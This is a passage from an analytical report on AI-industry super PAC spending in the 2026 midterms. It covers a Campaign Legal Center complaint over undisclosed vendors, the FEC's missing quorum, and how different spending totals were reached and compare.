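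Campaign Legal Center bases its legal argument on a 1983 FEC opinion that allowed a campaign to report payments to its media vendor without listing the vendor's subcontractors. That vendor was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern meet none of these conditions and that the super PACs must therefore name the final recipients. It also cites Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which settled with the FEC after paying an Iowa state senator through one of its vendors.

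Leading the Future told WIRED that its tactics are legal, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The evidence against it is circumstantial, since public records don't show who runs the companies or whether they have employees. FEC commissioners have disagreed about the rule. In an earlier case, three voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only if the first company was merely a conduit. By that standard, it would matter a great deal whether Summit Ridge and Lantern did any of the work themselves.

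The FEC has not been able to settle the question. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and in October it had only two (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*, 2026). A Senate committee advanced two nominees on December 1 (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026), and the full Senate was expected to vote on December 7 (Greenwood, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026).

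If both nominees were confirmed, the FEC would have exactly four members, and all four would have to agree before it could investigate. The complaint would also join a backlog that the news outlet NOTUS put at hundreds of cases in May.

Even if the complaint is right that the super PACs hid their vendors, the totals compared here would not change. If Think Big pays Lantern $100,000 for an ad and Lantern pays a television station $90,000, the independent expenditure is $100,000 whether or not the station is named.

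Naming the vendors could also show how much of the money the companies kept. It would help outsiders look for illegal coordination by showing whether a vendor worked for a candidate the super PAC was supporting. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid criticism for working against AI regulation. They may also have feared losing business from one party if it learned they were working for a network that supports both.

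### Business Insider's July total

Business Insider put AI-linked spending at more than $65 million by July 26, much higher than other summer counts of federal spending. White's tracker, which covers more than the two big networks, showed only $55.5 million about three weeks later, so Business Insider must have counted additional groups or other kinds of money.

The most likely addition is spending on state races. The Tech Oversight Project's count, which included state-level groups, had passed $54 million by June 12. Jobs and Democracy PAC then spent about $11 million more on the Bores primary, which brings the total to $65 million. Think Big's last ads against Bores would raise it further.

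Counting transfers as spending could produce almost the same number. White's page showed $45.5 million in spending by the two networks in July, and Leading the Future had passed $20 million to its affiliates in the second quarter. Adding these gives $65.5 million but counts much of the money twice. The figures are consistent with double counting, but state spending is the better explanation because it doesn't require a mistake and a similar count already existed.

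### Narrow and broad totals

The best argument for counting only independent expenditures is that other people can check the result, because each entry lists a committee, a date, an amount and a candidate. When two counts of the Bores primary differ by $1.9 million, readers can trace most of the gap to one committee's filings. People outside Public First Action cannot trace its $80 million in this way.

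Narrow totals also make groups easier to compare. An ad for a House candidate counts the same way whether American Mission or Defending Our Values PAC buys it. But fundraising announcements may include pledges, nonprofit budgets or state committees, and groups may differ in what they include.

But counting only independent expenditures leaves out nearly a third of the money disbursed by Leading the Future and its affiliates, Think Big and American Mission. The affiliates spent $38.7 million through the Delaware companies, and Leading the Future disbursed about $12 million beyond its transfers to them. The total is about $51 million without counting those transfers twice, compared with $35.1 million in independent expenditures by the two affiliates. Including Build American AI would increase the share left out.

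Broad totals come closer to what the networks spent to influence AI policy, but not all of that spending was about the midterms. An influencer's video promoting American AI, for example, may be meant to help win an election, pass a law or improve the industry's reputation. Listing candidate ads, running costs, state races and nonprofit budgets separately is more useful than combining them, because readers can then see which amounts come from public filings and which from the groups' own announcements.
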